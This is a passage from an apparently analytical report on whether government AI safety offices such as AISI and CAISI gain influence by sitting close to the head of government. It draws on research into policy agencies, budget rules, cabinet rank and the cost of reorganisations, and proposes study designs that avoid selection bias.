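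Mazur called the evidence on agency design inconclusive. She compared six characteristics, including leadership and closeness, across small groups of debates, and several agencies often took part in the same debate. The researchers also had to judge whether an agency had changed how people argued about an issue, which is harder to code than whether a law passed.

Later work by the same scholars also did not identify a single best design. In *Gender Machineries Worldwide*, a paper for the World Bank, McBride and Mazur (2012) observed that several agencies with one issue each, such as health or education, can be more effective than a large ministry responsible for everything. This is mildly encouraging for specialist offices like AISI or CAISI, but a reason for caution about the Super Intelligence Force, which covers all of AI policy.

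### Finance ministers and the value of a cabinet post

An office near the head of government still has to get its money from somebody else. In *Electoral Institutions, Cabinet Negotiations, and Budget Deficits in the European Union*, Mark Hallerberg and Jürgen von Hagen studied budgets in the 15 countries then in the European Union, covering 1981 to 1994.

The research started from a problem that affects every cabinet. Suppose a programme costs £100 million and its only benefits are £30 million for the voters one minister cares about, who pay a tenth of the taxes. The programme costs those voters £10 million, so the minister asks for it even though the country as a whole loses £70 million. If every minister does this, total spending grows too large.

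Hallerberg and von Hagen found that governments kept deficits lower if they either gave the finance minister strong powers over the budget or bound all ministers to spending targets negotiated in advance. A strong finance minister suited one-party governments. Coalitions did better with targets, because their parties might not trust a finance minister from another party. Under either system, a spending minister's access to the head of government matters less. This fits the British climate department's experience with the Treasury's cap on energy levies.

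The sample is small, and governments that already wanted to borrow less may have chosen stricter rules. The study also measures whole budgets, so it cannot show whether an AI office near the prime minister gets a larger share of a fixed total.

Research on ministerial rank relies mostly on expert opinion. In *The Missing Piece* (2005), James Druckman and Paul Warwick reported a survey that asked specialists on 14 Western European countries to rate each cabinet post relative to an ordinary one, which scored 1. A post worth 50% more would score 1.5. Prime ministers generally scored highest, and finance was among the most valuable departments. Two ministers with the same formal rank can therefore hold posts of very different value.

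The ratings measure how much parties want a post, which may reflect its budget, its prestige or the chance to appoint friends. They don't show whether the minister wins arguments. The survey also didn't cover posts like Narayan's, which come with a seat at cabinet meetings but no department of their own.

### What a reorganisation costs

British research gives the best estimates of what it costs to move government functions around. In *Making and Breaking Whitehall Departments* (Institute for Government, 2010), Anne White and Patrick Dunleavy put the cost of a new department at about £15 million in its first year and warned that the loss of productivity could last up to two years. In *Creating and dismantling government departments* (2019), Tim Durrant and Gemma Tetlow of the same institute estimated that loss at up to £34 million.

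The National Audit Office counted more than 90 reorganisations of departments and other public bodies between May 2005 and June 2009. It estimated that 51 of them had cost about £780 million, or roughly £15 million each. Costs vary widely, and merging departments with different pay scales can cost far more than the average because staff on the lower scale expect a rise. Several departments changed at once in 2026, so Dunlop's estimate that the restructuring could cost hundreds of millions of pounds is high but plausible.

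These figures are rough because departments did not routinely report what each change cost, and lost productivity is especially hard to measure when a department produces mostly advice and legislation. The studies also covered costs in more detail than benefits, which might take years to appear.

Moving a small office with its staff and budget intact should cost much less than creating a department. AISI had a budget of £66 million in 2025/26. If it lost a tenth of its work for six months while its managers dealt with new computer systems and reporting lines, the lost work would be worth about £3.3 million. The delay could matter more than the money, because developers replace their models quickly.

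### Why leaders' choices distort the comparison

Leaders place offices close to them when they already care about the issues those offices handle, so comparing central offices with distant ones also means comparing leaders who care about an issue with leaders who don't.

In a hypothetical set of 100 countries with one AI office each, half the leaders care about AI safety. Of those 50 leaders, 40 put the office at the centre of government, while only 10 of the other 50 do. Placement has no effect in this example. An office wins 60% of its disputes if the country's leader cares about AI safety and 20% otherwise, wherever it is. The central offices would still win 52% of their disputes on average, and the distant ones 28%. A researcher who did not know the leaders' views would wrongly attribute this gap of 24 percentage points to placement.

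There is evidence that political attention shapes government structure. Kuipers and colleagues describe a study of Denmark in which large changes in political attention to an issue affected the number of ministries. Another study, of nine Western European countries, examined how parties redesign ministries when they form coalitions. Britain's climate department survived in 2010 partly because of coalition bargaining.

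The bias can also run the other way, because a leader may bring an office closer when it is failing. A White House official said poor coordination with Commerce was the reason for the plan to move CAISI's leaders. If a failing office moves to the centre and keeps failing, central placement will look less effective than it is.

Many studies control for the leader's party, but this removes only part of the problem, because two prime ministers from the same party can differ a great deal in how much they care about AI. Their speeches before taking office would be a better measure, though politicians sometimes promise attention that they don't later give.

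The best observational study would use moves that happened for reasons unrelated to the office. Suppose a prime minister breaks up a department to satisfy a coalition partner, and several small technical offices happen to land in the centre of government. Researchers could compare the change in those offices' success rate with the change at similar offices that stayed put. If the moved offices went from winning 30% of disputes to 45%, and the others from 30% to 40%, the estimated effect of the move would be 5 percentage points. The estimate would be sound only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the move. The break-up of the British science department doesn't qualify, because Burnham deliberately moved AI to the centre.

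A government could also run an experiment without moving anybody. AISI could write down what it wanted officials to do about each new finding, then send a randomly chosen half of the findings straight to the prime minister's office and the rest through the usual departmental route. Researchers would check after a fixed period whether officials had acted. The experiment would need about 80 findings on each route to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in the share acted on, at the usual significance level. AISI might take years to produce that many. Researchers would have to exclude urgent findings, because nobody should delay a warning about a dangerous model for an experiment.

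Interviews could show why one route worked better. In Norway, Kühn (2021) combined survey data on 1,031 officials with 11 interviews to separate the influence a ministry gains from having units that mirror an agency's from the influence it gains when staff share a background or location. A cheaper test, adapted from Druckman and Warwick, would ask experts to rate imaginary AI ministers whose rank, department and budget varied at random. The ratings would still be opinions, but the leader's real preferences could not distort them.

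### Which predictions hold up

The best-supported prediction is that a statute helps an American office survive a change of president. Lewis found this effect in a large sample, and it held under several methods. The prediction that a statute matters less in Britain is untested, because most executive agencies there have no statute of their own to compare.

Under the access argument, a direct route to the head of government should help an office mainly when that leader already sympathizes with it. The evidence on women's policy agencies fits this fairly well, because closeness helped only on some issues and sympathetic policymakers were present in most of the successes on abortion and prostitution. The evidence gives weaker support to the argument that resources matter more, since successful agencies differed from the others in budget and staff on those two issues but not on political representation.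 The selection problem affects both interpretations, because a sympathetic government may also have given the agency its staff and its position.

Norwegian ministry officials had different priorities from agency officials, even when their rank and tasks were similar, which is evidence that placement has some effect. This difference also gives outsiders a reason to trust a central office somewhat less. But none of these researchers asked outsiders whether they trusted central offices less, and none measured an effect on outcomes such as launch dates or chip allocations.

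The results may also not apply to AI offices because of which agencies were studied. Lewis left out research institutions and units too small for the official government manual, so his data might not have included an office like CAISI. The median agency in his later study had existed for ten years, while AISI and CAISI were three years old in November 2026. A young office's influence could depend more on its director's friendships with developers than on its place in the government, and the office could lose that influence when the director left.

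A women's policy agency could also succeed by persuading its own government to change a law or persuading a party to adopt a quota, whereas AISI needs a company's permission before it can test the company's model.
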